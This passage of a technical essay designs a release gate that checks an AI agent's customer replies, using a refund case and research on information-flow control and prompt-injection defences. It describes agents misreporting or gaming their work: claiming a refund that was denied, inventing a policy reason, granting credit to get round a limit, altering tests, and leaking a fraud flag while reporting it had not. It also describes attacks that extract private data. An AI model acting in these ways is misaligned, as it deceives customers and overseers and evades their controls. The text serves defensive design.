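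The shop could reserve the stricter rule for a few serious denials. Claude Code's checking model is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. An agent that attempts something similar during a refund run may be following an attacker's instructions, so the gate should hold even a reply unrelated to the attempt.

### Four drafts of the refund reply

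Suppose the gate has confirmed the customer's address, both required events concern order 7361, and the reply contains nothing from the fraud note. Only denial D-2207 remains open.

The agent writes, "Your refund has been processed." The gate holds the draft because the refund request was refused and the payment service has no record of the refund. The agent can correct the text. Alternatively, if a manager approves the $240 refund at 14:40 and it goes through, the gate can check the same draft again and release it.

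In another draft, the agent invents a reason for the refusal, saying that company policy doesn't allow refunds above $100. The draft meets all three conditions because it doesn't claim a refund was made, it contains no forbidden data, and the agent didn't make the payment by another route. The gate should still hold it because the reason is false, so the dependence test must also compare any reason a reply gives for a refusal with the recorded one. The reply "I'm not able to approve a refund of this size" would pass.

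An honest draft might read, "I can't issue this refund myself, so a colleague will review it." If the log contains a handover, with a case number and a responsible team, the gate releases the reply even though the denial is still open, because the reply correctly tells the customer that nobody has decided yet. Without a handover, the gate holds the reply, because nobody knows about the promised review and the customer could wait for weeks. To fix this, the application opens a case for the refund team, records it in the log, and resubmits the same reply to the gate.

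In the last draft, the agent doesn't mention the refund and writes, "We've added a $240 credit to your account as a gesture of goodwill." The grant issued at 14:02 includes no tool for adding credit, so this example assumes the shop had added one without its own limit. The draft is true, because the credit exists. The gate still holds it because the agent has given the customer $240 in value when the limit for that effect class is $100, and the manager who should have decided hasn't seen the case. The customer might also take the credit as the final answer to her claim, although she asked for her money back.

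Holding the reply doesn't remove the credit, which the customer may already see in her account, so the gate has to alert the manager, who can approve the credit, or reverse it and approve the refund. It would have been better for the executor to block the credit by counting refunds and credits towards one limit. A $20 credit would have stayed within that limit, and the gate could have released a reply about it as long as the reply also said the refund was undecided.

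### Timeouts, partial results and other open exceptions

A denial is only one kind of exception. The others don't involve a refusal, and the following table gives workable rules for five of them.

| Exception | What opens it | What can close it | What the closure records | Release while open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | A service doesn't answer within the time limit | A later read of the service's own record | The state found there, with its identifier | Yes, if the reply leaves the outcome open |
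| Partial result | A service returns less than it holds, or cuts a search short | A complete second read | Items expected and items returned | Yes, if the reply names the gap and gives no total |
| Failed test | The test software reports a failure | A pass on the final version, or a waiver by a named reviewer | The versions of code and test, or the reviewer's reason | Only as a draft for review |
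| Pending approval | The executor pauses a call | The decision of a named approver | Who decided, when, and for what amount | Yes, if the reply promises no outcome |
| Unfinished background work | The agent starts a job or another agent | The job's own final status | That status and the output | Only as a progress update |

The agent can't close any of these with its own statement. The preview documentation for AgentScope, a platform for running agents, sets similar rules. Text such as "I will continue later" doesn't count as success, and outstanding background work or an abnormal end to the run can't establish completion. Authorized agents may add evidence that the work meets its requirements, but they can't rewrite the requirements or bypass the review.

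A successful second attempt closes an exception only if the log links it to the failed one. In KAIJU, a failed call keeps its final status, and the replacement is a new entry that points back to the original. Without such a link, the gate couldn't determine whether a successful order lookup was meant to replace a failed one or concerned another order.

Some work continues after an exception opens. Cancelling a background job only requests that it stop, so AgentScope's documentation advises checking the job's final state. When a grant is revoked, Agentic Mesh would deny a call that hasn't started and cancel or hold one that is queued. A long read may finish, but its data gets a flag, which the gate should treat as an open exception on any result that uses the data.

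A coding agent could get rid of a test failure by changing the test, so the record that closes an exception must name the versions of both the test and the code. According to Anthropic, Claude Code blocks some of these shortcuts by default. The agent may not delete a test that guards a security feature, force that test to pass, or approve its own proposed code change.

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, content from tool results can't establish a user's consent. By the same logic, the line "manager approved" in a customer's email can't resolve the denied request for $240.

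Even a real approval may be careless. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than a manager would about the shop's money. But the decline within sessions is a good reason to ask people to close only the exceptions that need a decision, and to use a service's record to close the rest.

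An open exception can be unacceptable even when the agent discloses it. Guerin and Guerin asked a conventional agent for the distance from the Moon to the Sun "right now". Its one web search hit a usage limit, so it explained that it couldn't fetch the current figure and offered "a very accurate estimate" from memory. The estimate was close to the figure their own system worked out from search results, but the task required a current measurement, and no record in the agent's run supported the number. A gate should release the explanation and hold the estimate, unless the person who set the task has agreed to accept an estimate.

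Medicine is released under a similar rule. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires a specially qualified person to certify every batch before sale, and the batch stays in quarantine until then. This person may certify a batch despite an unexpected departure from the approved process only if the product still meets its registered specifications, someone has investigated the departure and corrected its cause, and the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. In MHRA's *Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016), the UK regulator gives the example of a product labelled for storage below 25°C that reaches up to 29°C for three days in transit, when existing data show no problem after three months at 30°C. The batch may qualify if the manufacturer had designed the shipment to stay within the limit. If the same thing keeps happening, it is no longer unexpected and the exemption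 ends. The manufacturer must also keep a record of every batch released this way. Some limits allow no exemption, including safety-related critical controls during manufacturing, according to EMA's *Questions and answers for biological medicinal products*. The shop could borrow most of this. A manager might waive one failed policy lookup after checking the policy by hand, but a lookup that fails every afternoon needs repair, and nobody should be able to waive the check on where a reply is going. The comparison is weaker on specifications, because a laboratory can test a batch however it was made, but whether a refund reply is true depends on what happened in the run.

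### Repeated denials

One denial may be a mistake by the agent or the checker, but a series is a reason to stop the run. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent normally continues after a block and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the model and asks a person. If the agent is running without a screen, the software ends the process instead. Anthropic gave the same limits in August 2026 and described the next step as a return to manual approvals.

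Three denied requests in a row suggest that the agent keeps trying to do the same forbidden thing. A single permitted call resets this count, so the separate limit of twenty catches an agent that mixes blocked requests with harmless ones.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose the numbers, but its error rate of 0.4% gives a rough idea of how strict they are. If wrong blocks were independent, the chance that three harmless calls in a row would all be blocked would be 0.004³, or about 1 in 16 million. Twenty wrong blocks would take about 5,000 harmless calls on average. In practice the errors aren't independent, because a checker that misreads an action once will probably misread a slightly altered version of it. Three blocks in a row can therefore still be mistakes, which is a good reason to ask a person before discarding the work.

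A refund run may involve fewer than ten tool calls, so it would never reach a limit of twenty. The shop might instead stop a run after two denied refunds. It should also count denials per ticket, because a workflow that restarts the agent after every failure would otherwise reset the count.

When a run is stopped at a limit, the agent may already have drafted a reply, and the application may have saved it. The gate should treat the stopped run as an open exception and hold the draft, even if it contains no false statements, until a person has looked at what the agent was trying to do.

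### What to tell the agent, and the customer

An agent that learns why the executor refused its call can use the explanation to correct its plan, or to find a way around the rule. Guerin and Guerin want to prevent the second by hiding the reason. Their software runs a tool t with parameters p for a user u only if

- t ∈ S
- I(t, p) ≤ min(σ, cₛ)
- C(t, p, u) = allow

S is the list of permitted tools, and I is the impact of the call: 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The impact may not exceed σ, the caller's limit for the task, or cₛ, the cap on that tool. C is the answer from the external clearance service. If someone asks the agent to delete a file in a task with σ = 1, the software blocks the call. The model receives only a notice that a step failed, which doesn't show whether the call was blocked or the tool broke.

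Guerin and Guerin argue that the model in an ordinary agent loop reads the reason for a rejection and can then rephrase the request, switch tools or probe the policy's limits. They cite an evaluation by Nasr and colleagues (2025) in which attackers who adapted to a defence's visible behaviour defeated all twelve defences tested. But those defences relied on training, prompts or filters around the model, not on an executor with fixed limits. Knowing that the spending limit is $100 doesn't help an agent exceed it if the executor adds up every payment correctly. Guerin and Guerin also mention Progent, a system that returns denials to the agent and recorded no successful attacks on a standard benchmark. Their own 40-query comparison measured speed and completion, so it doesn't show how much hiding the reason helps.

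Hiding a denial may encourage workarounds. When a step fails in KAIJU, a model proposes a replacement, which may use different parameters or another tool. This is useful after a breakdown, but after a denial the model is looking for another way to do what the software just refused. The software checks each new attempt, but one that uses a different tool could succeed if the rules have a gap.

Claude Code does the opposite and returns the reason for a block, with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. Anthropic points out that this also limits the damage from wrong blocks, since each one usually leads to a single retry instead of ending the session. *Sapien* returns denials to the agent partly because sending each one to the user would shift "the burden of enforcement onto the human".

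Another argument for openness is that a support agent has to explain the outcome to a customer. If the agent knows only that a step failed, it might write that the payment system has a technical problem, and the customer would try again the next day and get the same refusal. The agent might also invent a policy, as in the draft about refunds above $100.

The agent doesn't need the whole rule to write an honest reply, however. In one of Guerin and Guerin's examples, the clearance service refuses to let a drone enter a zone and tells the software that the zone lies outside authorized airspace. The software has the reason, even though the model never receives it. The shop could keep the full reason in the denial record and give the agent an approved sentence for each kind of refusal:

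| Kind of refusal | Sentence for the customer |
|---|---|
| Policy limit | "I can't approve this refund myself." |
| Refusal by a person | "A member of our team has reviewed your request and declined it." |
| Expired approval request | "Nobody has reviewed your request yet." |
| Technical failure | "Our payment system didn't respond, so we haven't issued the refund." |

These sentences don't reveal the $100 limit, so a dishonest customer can't learn from them how much to claim without a review. The gate can also check them easily by comparing each one with the kind of refusal in the record. A refusal based on a fraud rule needs more care because the reason itself may be confidential. The reply can leave that reason out, but it shouldn't blame a technical fault that never occurred.

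## Data classification and destination

A reply can be true and accurately report what the executor refused, but still go to someone who shouldn't read it. The account holder should receive the sentence "We've refunded $100 for the coffee grinder in order 7361." If it went to a stranger at the address on the ticket, the stranger would learn what she bought and how much the shop refunded. The shop's staff may read the fraud-risk note, but the customer may not, even though it is about her.

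The gate needs labels that state who may receive each piece of data, and it has to compare those labels with the people who will read the reply. If labels record only how sensitive the data is, and a shop marks every order "confidential", the gate must either hold all replies about orders or release them all, including those addressed to strangers. The task grant doesn't solve this, because it names a permitted destination but doesn't determine which data may go there.

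### Leaks without an attacker

Agents make these mistakes in routine work. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026), a joint study by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes, tested three unnamed models on 12 office and customer-service tasks, none of which involved an attacker. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times per model, for a total of 720 runs. A judge model checked each run against 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness (did the agent do the task?) and others for safety (did it handle the data properly?).

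Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs met every criterion, depending on the model, the institute and the set of tasks. The agents met 80% to 100% of the individual safety criteria, so a typical bad run contained one or two leaks among many correct steps. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop, and the agent was supposed to withhold supplier names and prices. In Singapore's tests, two of the models met all the correctness criteria in every run but never met all the safety criteria.

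In another task, much like the refund case, an agent found that a customer's record carried a critical risk level and reasoned that it must not share this. It then sent her a message that included her risk level and watchlist status and mentioned concerns about her past refunds. Afterwards it reported that it had informed her "without revealing internal risk flags".

Agents also got destinations wrong. In an onboarding task, some guessed a new employee's email address from the company's name instead of looking it up, at least eight times in all.

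Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's tests and 95.6% in Korea's. The two institutes' scores differed even on the same tasks, so they are a poor guide to how often a particular company's agent would leak data.

One of the Korean tasks shows why a single scale of secrecy isn't enough. The agent had to pass a customer's request to two partner firms. The firm that registers customers needed the contract plan and payment status but was not to receive the customer's name. The delivery firm needed her name and address but nothing about the contract, so neither firm has a higher clearance than the other.

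### A rule for release

Information-flow control is the branch of computer security that deals with this problem. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula formalized the rule that a program that has read secret material may not write to a less secret place. Dorothy Denning's 1976 lattice model generalized this idea. A lattice is a set of labels, ordered by how restrictive they are, in which any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

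For the shop, a label can simply be a set of permitted readers, as in the system that Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, describe. If label ℓ₁ has readers R₁ and label ℓ₂ has readers R₂, then

- ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ (ℓ₂ is at least as restrictive) when R₂ ⊆ R₁
- ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ (the join) has the readers R₁ ∩ R₂

The result takes the join of everything the run has read, o₁ to oₙ:

ℓ(result) = ℓ(o₁) ⊔ ℓ(o₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(oₙ)

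The gate releases the result to destination d only if ℓ(result) ⊑ ℓ(d), where ℓ(result) carries over the labels of the result's inputs (label propagation) and ℓ(d) lists the people who can read what arrives at d. Everyone at the destination must therefore be permitted to read everything that went into the result.

In the refund case, anyone may read the refund policy. The customer, the support staff and the fraud team may read order 7361. Only the support staff and the fraud team may read the fraud-risk note. The verdicts are:

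| Destination | Run that read the policy and the order | Run that also read the note |
|---|---|---|
| Address on the ticket | Hold | Hold |
| Address on the account | Release | Hold |
| Fraud team's queue | Release | Release |

In the first run, correcting the address is enough. In the second, the join leaves only staff as permitted readers, so the gate holds the reply even when it is going to the right customer. By the same calculation, a message that combined the contract details with the customer's address could go to neither partner firm.

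Labels can also record how far to trust data. In the simplest version, set out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from untrusted data is untrusted. These integrity labels matter for destinations because, as Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA*, an attacker doesn't have to plant an instruction. The agent can follow exactly the steps its user intended and still send a message or a payment to an address that the attacker supplied. In the refund case, the address on the ticket should therefore be labeled "untrusted".

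### Why labels climb until nothing can leave

The gate held the second run's reply without establishing that it contained anything from the note. An ordinary agent puts everything it reads into one context, and the model can draw on any of it when writing each sentence. The finished text doesn't show which sources influenced it, so a cautious gate has to treat the text as if all of them did.

Each time a run reads data, the set of permitted readers stays the same or shrinks. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a release check has failed for this reason, further reading cannot make it pass. As with Silverlock's Trust Ratchet, most refund runs would be unable to reply to the customer, because they read the record that contains the note.

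Girrens and Wang measured how much strict labels reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. Their agent writes a complete plan before any tool runs, and software checks every flow of data in the plan. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. With the label checks on, no attack succeeded, but task completion in runs without an attack fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version in which later requests reuse earlier results, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded.

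Integrity labels caused most of this loss, because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information, such as the amount on an invoice. The figures therefore don't show how much useful work confidentiality labels alone would block.

SPA also stores each result with its label. If an agent summarizes the fraud note on Monday and another request uses the summary on Tuesday, the summary is still restricted to staff. If the summary were stored without its label, a gate that checked only Tuesday's reads would miss that restriction.

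Some systems slow the buildup of restrictions by estimating which inputs influenced a piece of text and joining only those inputs' labels. This allows more text to be released, but a wrong estimate drops a restriction that should have applied. Other systems keep the data separate from the start, so there are fewer labels to join.

### Keeping data from the planner

CaMeL, a 2025 design, splits the work between two models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how it works:

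1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside data, and writes a program that calls the tools.
2. An interpreter runs the program and keeps the tools' outputs in variables. The privileged model never sees them.
3. When a step requires understanding text, a quarantined model without any tools processes it.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call.

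For the refund, the privileged model might write:

```
order   = read_order(7361)
record  = read_customer(order.customer)
rules   = check_policy(order)
reply   = write_reply(order, rules)
submit(reply, to = record.account_email)
```

The run has read the fraud note, which is part of the customer record. But the text of the reply depends only on the order and the policy, so the customer is still permitted to read it. Because each value has its own label, the gate doesn't need to combine the labels of everything in the run.

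*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while task performance stayed comparable. However, the privileged model has to write code for outputs it hasn't seen. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, the researchers had to document every tool's output format before the agents could do reasonable work. They consider this a modest, one-time job. Girrens and Wang add that CaMeL's guarantees depend on a correct and complete policy for each tool.

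A program can also reveal information from the note without copying its text. If it sends one letter when the risk level is critical and another when it isn't, a customer who knows about both letters can tell which group she is in. SPA's checks cover such conditions as well as direct copying. But if a shop sends high-risk customers to a supervisor, the referral itself reveals something about their risk level, and the shop has to decide whether it can accept that.

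*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) introduced FIDES, which lets the model plan as it goes and keeps a running label for the model's context. When a tool returns restricted data, FIDES can hide it behind a variable name, and the model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the contents. If the model needs to read them, the context takes on the data's label, and FIDES checks later tool calls more strictly. In the refund case, the agent could use the email address from the customer record without opening the whole record, and the note would stay out of its context. The paper reports that FIDES performed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks securely with "a modest loss in utility".

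### Recovery after a block

Even with these precautions, an agent will sometimes read something that blocks its next step, and APPA is designed for that situation. Before each tool call, it works out the label the call would produce. This catches a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step, which a check of the agent's current label would allow. After the call, APPA checks the actual output before the model sees it.

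If a check fails, APPA lists the ways in which the agent may continue:

- Someone with authority approves this one call. The label doesn't change, so the next call needs a new approval.
- An approved function, called a sanitizer, produces a cleaned version of the data.
- An approved classifier labels data that had no label, up to a limit set in advance.
- A temporary copy of the agent, the child branch, reads the restricted data. It returns only values in a fixed form, such as a yes or no.

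The child branch suits the refund case. The child reads the customer record and reports "supervisor review needed: yes". The main agent never sees the note, so the main agent's label can stay unchanged. But the "yes" still comes from the note, and Kravchenko and colleagues stress that checking the form of an answer doesn't declassify it. The shop must therefore have approved in advance that this one fact may influence the reply to a customer.

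The paper tests APPA on AgentThreatBench, a set of known threats to agents, and on Bench-Corp, its own set of multi-step office tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without child branches and 35.0% without suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so the security came from blocking, while recovery allowed the agent to complete much of its useful work.

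Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36% to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks on them succeeded. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both configurations, and these did not include several of the rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as those about the exact recipient of a message, so the results don't show that FIDES is insecure.

### Separate channels for the user and the cloud model

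Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, assume that the cloud-hosted model running the agent may be hostile, and keep classified data out of its context. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in Scala 3. A compiler checks each program before it runs and rejects any that could leak classified data.

Classified text comes in a wrapper. A program may transform it, but only with functions that can't write a file, use the network or have any other outside effect. When a program prints a wrapped value, the cloud model receives "Classified(\*\*\*\*)", while the user's own screen shows the content. The agent can also pass the value to a trusted local model, for example to get a summary, which is also returned in a wrapper.

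TACIT assumes that the user is allowed to see the classified data. In the refund case, the person chatting with the agent is the customer, so the second channel would have to end at a staff member's screen.

Odersky and colleagues ran 131 trials with each of two models, using planted instructions or the user's own request to try to extract secrets. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in the agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 protected the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%, but MiniMax did so in only 3 of the 11 trials where the user asked for secrets directly or claimed false authority. The wrapper's protection didn't depend on how well a model resisted such requests.

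Writing programs instead of tool calls barely affected performance on ordinary tasks. Three models did better on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, and one did worse on SWE-bench Lite, a set of programming problems (41.7% against 43.3%). TACIT doesn't stop an agent from signalling a secret through timing, and it can't control what an approved external command does.

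| System | Year | Test | Useful work | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 2025 | AgentDojo | Comparable task performance | Nearly all attacks stopped |
| FIDES | 2025 | AgentDojo | Modest loss | Wide range of tasks done securely |
| TACIT | 2026 | Its authors' own safety test | 99.2% and 90.0%, by model | No secret in the output in 262 trials |
| APPA | 2026 | AgentThreatBench | 64.2–76.7% | No successful attack in 720 runs |
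| APPA | 2026 | Bench-Corp | 87–91% | No successful attack in 600 runs |
| SPA | 2026 | AgentDojo | 29.0% | 0% of attacks succeeded |
| SPA | 2026 | AgentDojo with several requests | 35.3% | 0.2% of attacks succeeded |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what counts as a success. Kravchenko and colleagues report that they left out AgentDojo because frontier models now resist its attacks without any defence. If so, a low attack success rate on AgentDojo is weak evidence that a defence works on a current model.

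### FlowSeal

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) describes FlowSeal, the closest of these systems to a release gate. FlowSeal protects a personal agent that holds someone's private records and deals with other people on that person's behalf. The paper starts from a weakness in defences that only give the model instructions. The model has to recognize that a request raises a privacy issue before it can apply the instructions, and the requester controls much of what the model reads.

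Three new attacks make a disclosure look like ordinary work. One reveals private facts through the agent's actions, without the agent writing them down. A strict set of instructions had held earlier attacks to 1.9–3.0% of the sensitive items, but the new attacks obtained 43.8–75.6% against the same instructions.

FlowSeal takes the decision out of the conversation:

1. Before the agent starts, the system registers each sensitive record with its owner, its category and the people who may receive it. This information comes from the owner or from sources such as email sender fields and document permissions. The model doesn't judge what is sensitive.
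2. An interceptor, a piece of code outside the model's context, handles every tool call. When the agent reads something, the interceptor notes which registered records it contains. A summary of two records needs permission for both.
3. When the agent tries to write or share something, the interceptor looks up the recipient. Trusted recipients get it and blacklisted ones don't.
4. For an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the protected records with the proposed text. It doesn't see the conversation, so the requester's framing can't reach it directly. It answers only SAFE or BLOCKED.
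5. After a block, the agent may ask the owner for consent. If she agrees, the recipient may have those records.

The release condition adds one alternative to the basic rule. The agent may write content c to destination d only if

ℓ(c) ⊑ ℓ(d) or declassify(c, d) = SAFE

Declassification is an authorized decision to lower or remove a label. Here, the separate model makes that decision. Shim and colleagues prove that protected content can reach an uncleared recipient only if that model wrongly outputs SAFE. The proof assumes that the tools work correctly and that the registered labels are right.

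Across eight sets of attacks, FlowSeal leaked 0% to 3.3% of the sensitive items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best baseline, a simpler set of instructions that leaked 13.3% to 54.7% under the new attacks. The other baselines completed 25.1% to 60.7%. Shim and colleagues also removed parts of FlowSeal and repeated the test with one of the new attacks:

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
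|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No privacy instructions for the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| No content check, unknown recipients blocked | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| No content check, unknown recipients allowed | 24.9% | 79.4% |

In the fourth row, labels rose and nothing could lower them. Every recipient was unknown and the owners ignored all requests for consent, so the agent completed no tasks. In practice, an owner would approve some recipients.

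The 72.4% covers only tasks that required no private data. In another test, the owner agreed to every disclosure she was asked about, and the right outcome was to share the records. Agents with FlowSeal did so in 32.7% of cases, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the four baselines. Shim and colleagues attribute this to agents asking for consent less often, an average of 0.71 times per run compared with 0.92 to 1.01. That can't be the whole reason, because agents with FlowSeal also made fewer disclosures per request. A shop with such a gate might protect its private data but fail to give customers information they are entitled to.

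Most tests used DeepSeek-V3.2 in a simulation. With two other models, leakage under one attack was still at most 1.9%. On real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage under one attack was 34.7% with an earlier defence and zero with FlowSeal, but this test counted only facts that appeared word for word. FlowSeal added about two cents to the cost of a run and 37% to its duration.

Shim and colleagues claim that FIDES leaves enforcement to the model and would therefore fail against their attacks, but they didn't test it. Girrens and Wang, however, describe FIDES as checking tool calls by fixed rules, as do Kravchenko and colleagues.

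FlowSeal treats the person whom the data describes as its owner, and always lets that person receive it. Under that rule, the customer in the refund case would get the fraud note. To prevent this, the shop would have to register the fraud team as the note's owner.

### Scanning for patterns

A simpler check, also common, searches outgoing text for patterns such as the format of a card number, password or access token. It is fast and gives the same result each time. It works best for credentials, which have a recognizable form and which almost no one has a legitimate reason to read. In one task in Baek and colleagues' study, agents copied a customer's access tokens into an email to the company's own engineers. A scanner set to detect that token format could have stopped the email.

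The same scanner would do badly with the fraud-risk note:

| Text in the reply to the customer | Pattern scanner | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "internal_risk_level: critical" | Stops it, if the shop has listed the field name | Hold |
| "Your earlier refunds mean we have to look at this one more closely" | Finds nothing | Hold |
| "The team that handles suspicious claims will contact you" | Finds nothing | Hold |
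| The customer's own postal address | May stop it as personal data | Release |

The second reply paraphrases the note, and the third lets the customer infer what it contains. The last reply is harmless because she already knows her own address, but the scanner has no information about who will read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also contrasts fragile string matching with checks based on where data came from.

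Shim and colleagues argue that comparing texts by numerical similarity, another common method, fails on short or restructured replies. They support this part of their argument only by reasoning, since they didn't test a pattern scanner or a similarity check against FlowSeal. Their own content check missed some paraphrases too, and it sometimes blocked text that only mentioned a protected record by name. They suggest running a quick pattern scan first and using the model for what remains.

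### Who may declassify

Zhou and Zhang distinguish declassification from endorsement, which is a decision to let less trusted data influence a protected action. The refund case may need both. The fraud team would declassify the account review by agreeing that the customer may learn about it, and an employee would endorse the new email address by confirming that it belongs to her. These decisions are separate, and the manager who approves the $240 has made neither.

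The agent shouldn't declassify anything, since a mistaken or manipulated agent could then approve its own leak. TACIT requires a permission that the agent never holds to unwrap classified data. APPA allows a person, a fixed rule or another model to approve a release, but only within limits the company registered beforehand. The approval applies only to the exact call, so the agent can't get a harmless message approved and then send a different one.

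A release gate has to check that the source of an approval was entitled to give it, even when the answer is only "yes" or "no". Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks for just such an answer on whether a draft may go outside the company. A "yes" carries very little information, but it can release a confidential document.

When a result draws on several owners' data, each owner has to agree to its release. Asking each time would be slow for routine replies, so the shop could have its fraud team approve a few sentences in advance. "A colleague will review your request" is a good candidate if the agent uses it both for refunds over $100 and for customers with a risk flag, because a customer who receives it can't tell which reason applies to her. If the shop used it only for flagged customers, the sentence would reveal the flag.

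### Errors in the labels

A gate that applies the rule perfectly still gives wrong verdicts if the labels are wrong. In the refund case, the most likely error is putting one label on the whole customer record, which contains both the customer's email address and the fraud note. If the database marks the whole record as staff-only, the agent can't use her name in a reply. If it marks the whole record as readable by the customer, the gate can let the fraud note out. The shop needs to label each field separately.

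Field labels fail when people put information in the wrong place. If an employee types "possible fraud, check before shipping" into the delivery instructions, a field that customers are allowed to see, the agent can quote it to the customer and every label check will pass. FlowSeal has a similar gap, because its interceptor recognizes only records that someone has registered.

Many tools return data without labels. APPA treats such data as unknown and lets the agent work with it until a release depends on the missing label. If no approved classifier can supply the label, APPA blocks the release. A company can therefore start using APPA before it has labelled all its data, though a classifier that is too permissive can still let restricted data out, up to the limit the company has set for that classifier.

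Tool labels also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a tool may start sending its inputs to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. Permission to use the tool then covers a disclosure that nobody approved, so the company must review the label whenever the tool changes.

The destination's label can also be wrong. The address on the customer's account may belong to a mailbox she shares with her family, and the fraud team's queue may be open to an outside contractor. In the release rule, ℓ(d) should list everyone who can read what is sent there, but the shop often knows only who is supposed to have access.

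The shop can test for some of these errors using invented customer records. It fills each restricted field with a distinctive phrase, runs ordinary refund requests, and searches the replies for those phrases. Any match means that restricted data can reach a reply despite the labels. The test won't find paraphrases, so a person also has to read a sample of the replies.

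## From separate checks to one verdict

A reply can pass the grant check, fail the destination check and contain a false sentence. The gate needs a procedure that turns these findings into one of five outcomes:

```
decide(result, destination, grant, log, labels, policy, attempt):

    findings = exact checks:
        grant        forged, or issued for another run    → refuse
                     expired                              → hold
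        destination  prohibited by policy                 → refuse
                     not confirmed                        → hold
        evidence     required event missing               → hold
        denials      same effect obtained another way     → hold
        exceptions   one that must close before release   → hold
        labels       restricted passage, easy to cut      → redact
                     other restricted content             → hold

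    if findings contain "refuse": return refuse

    findings += model checks:
        statements   contradicted by the log              → revise
                     impossible to decide                 → hold

    for each required check without an answer: findings += hold
    if findings contain "revise" and attempt ≥ 3: findings += hold

    return the strictest finding:
        refuse > hold > revise > redact > release
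```

A refusal is final for this result, and the staff who handle held replies can't overturn it. A held reply waits for a person. A "revise" verdict returns the draft to the agent with the findings, which keeps the reply inside the process without an employee having to read it.

"Redact" cuts out a passage, and the gate then runs the procedure again on the shortened text because a cut can change the meaning. For example, removing "subject to a fraud review" from "We'll refund you subject to a fraud review" leaves an unconditional promise of a refund.

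### Why the strictest finding wins

If the outcomes rank from 0 (release) to 4 (refuse) and check i returns vᵢ, the verdict is

V = max(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

The order of the checks therefore can't change the verdict, and an extra check can make it stricter but never more lenient.

A refusal outranks a hold because a reviewer could otherwise approve something that policy prohibits. Suppose a reply has a forged grant and an unconfirmed address. If the gate only held it, an employee might confirm the address and send a reply that nobody had authorized.

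A hold outranks a pass because the checks examine different things. A correct order lookup says nothing about who owns an email address, so five passes shouldn't outvote one unconfirmed recipient. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026) applies the same principle to quality scores:

Accept = (g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₖ) ∧ (q ≥ θ)

Each g is a mandatory check, q is a quality score and θ is its threshold. Under this rule, good writing can't make up for a missing evidence event.

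Sometimes a check can't run. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) has each mandatory check return pass, fail or unknown, and never treats "unknown" as a pass. It also separates a hold, which waits for a missing fact, from an escalation, which goes to someone with authority, and ranks the outcomes in the order deny, escalate, hold, allow. If the shop's payment service is down, the gate can wait for it to come back without involving an employee, but an unconfirmed address needs a person.

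A configuration error could also switch off every check. The list of findings would then be empty, and a program that blocks outputs only when a fault is reported would release everything. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026), a design for checking answers based on retrieved documents, has a separate "not evaluable" state for when there are no results. The procedure above covers this case by going through the list of required checks instead of the list of results received.

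Exact checks come first because they take little compute and a refusal makes the slower model checks unnecessary. They are also harder to manipulate. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, warns that a model exposed to the same untrusted content as the request may wrongly rate the request as low-risk. AWS recommends that fixed rules determine the risk level, with a model's assessment as an optional input. In the procedure above, an attacker who manipulates the model check can make it miss a fault but can't cancel a hold from an exact check.

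### The refund reply at the gate

Suppose that at 14:11 the support agent submits this draft, addressed to the email on the ticket: "Your refund of $240 is on its way. internal_risk_level: critical."

| Check | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Genuine, right run, valid until 14:32 | Pass |
| Destination | Differs from the address on the account | Hold |
| Evidence | Both events concern order 7361 | Pass |
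| Denials | $240 refund denied, no other payment or credit made | Pass |
| Exceptions | None besides the denial | Pass |
| Labels | One line copied from the fraud note | Redact |
| Statements | The payment service has no refund | Revise |

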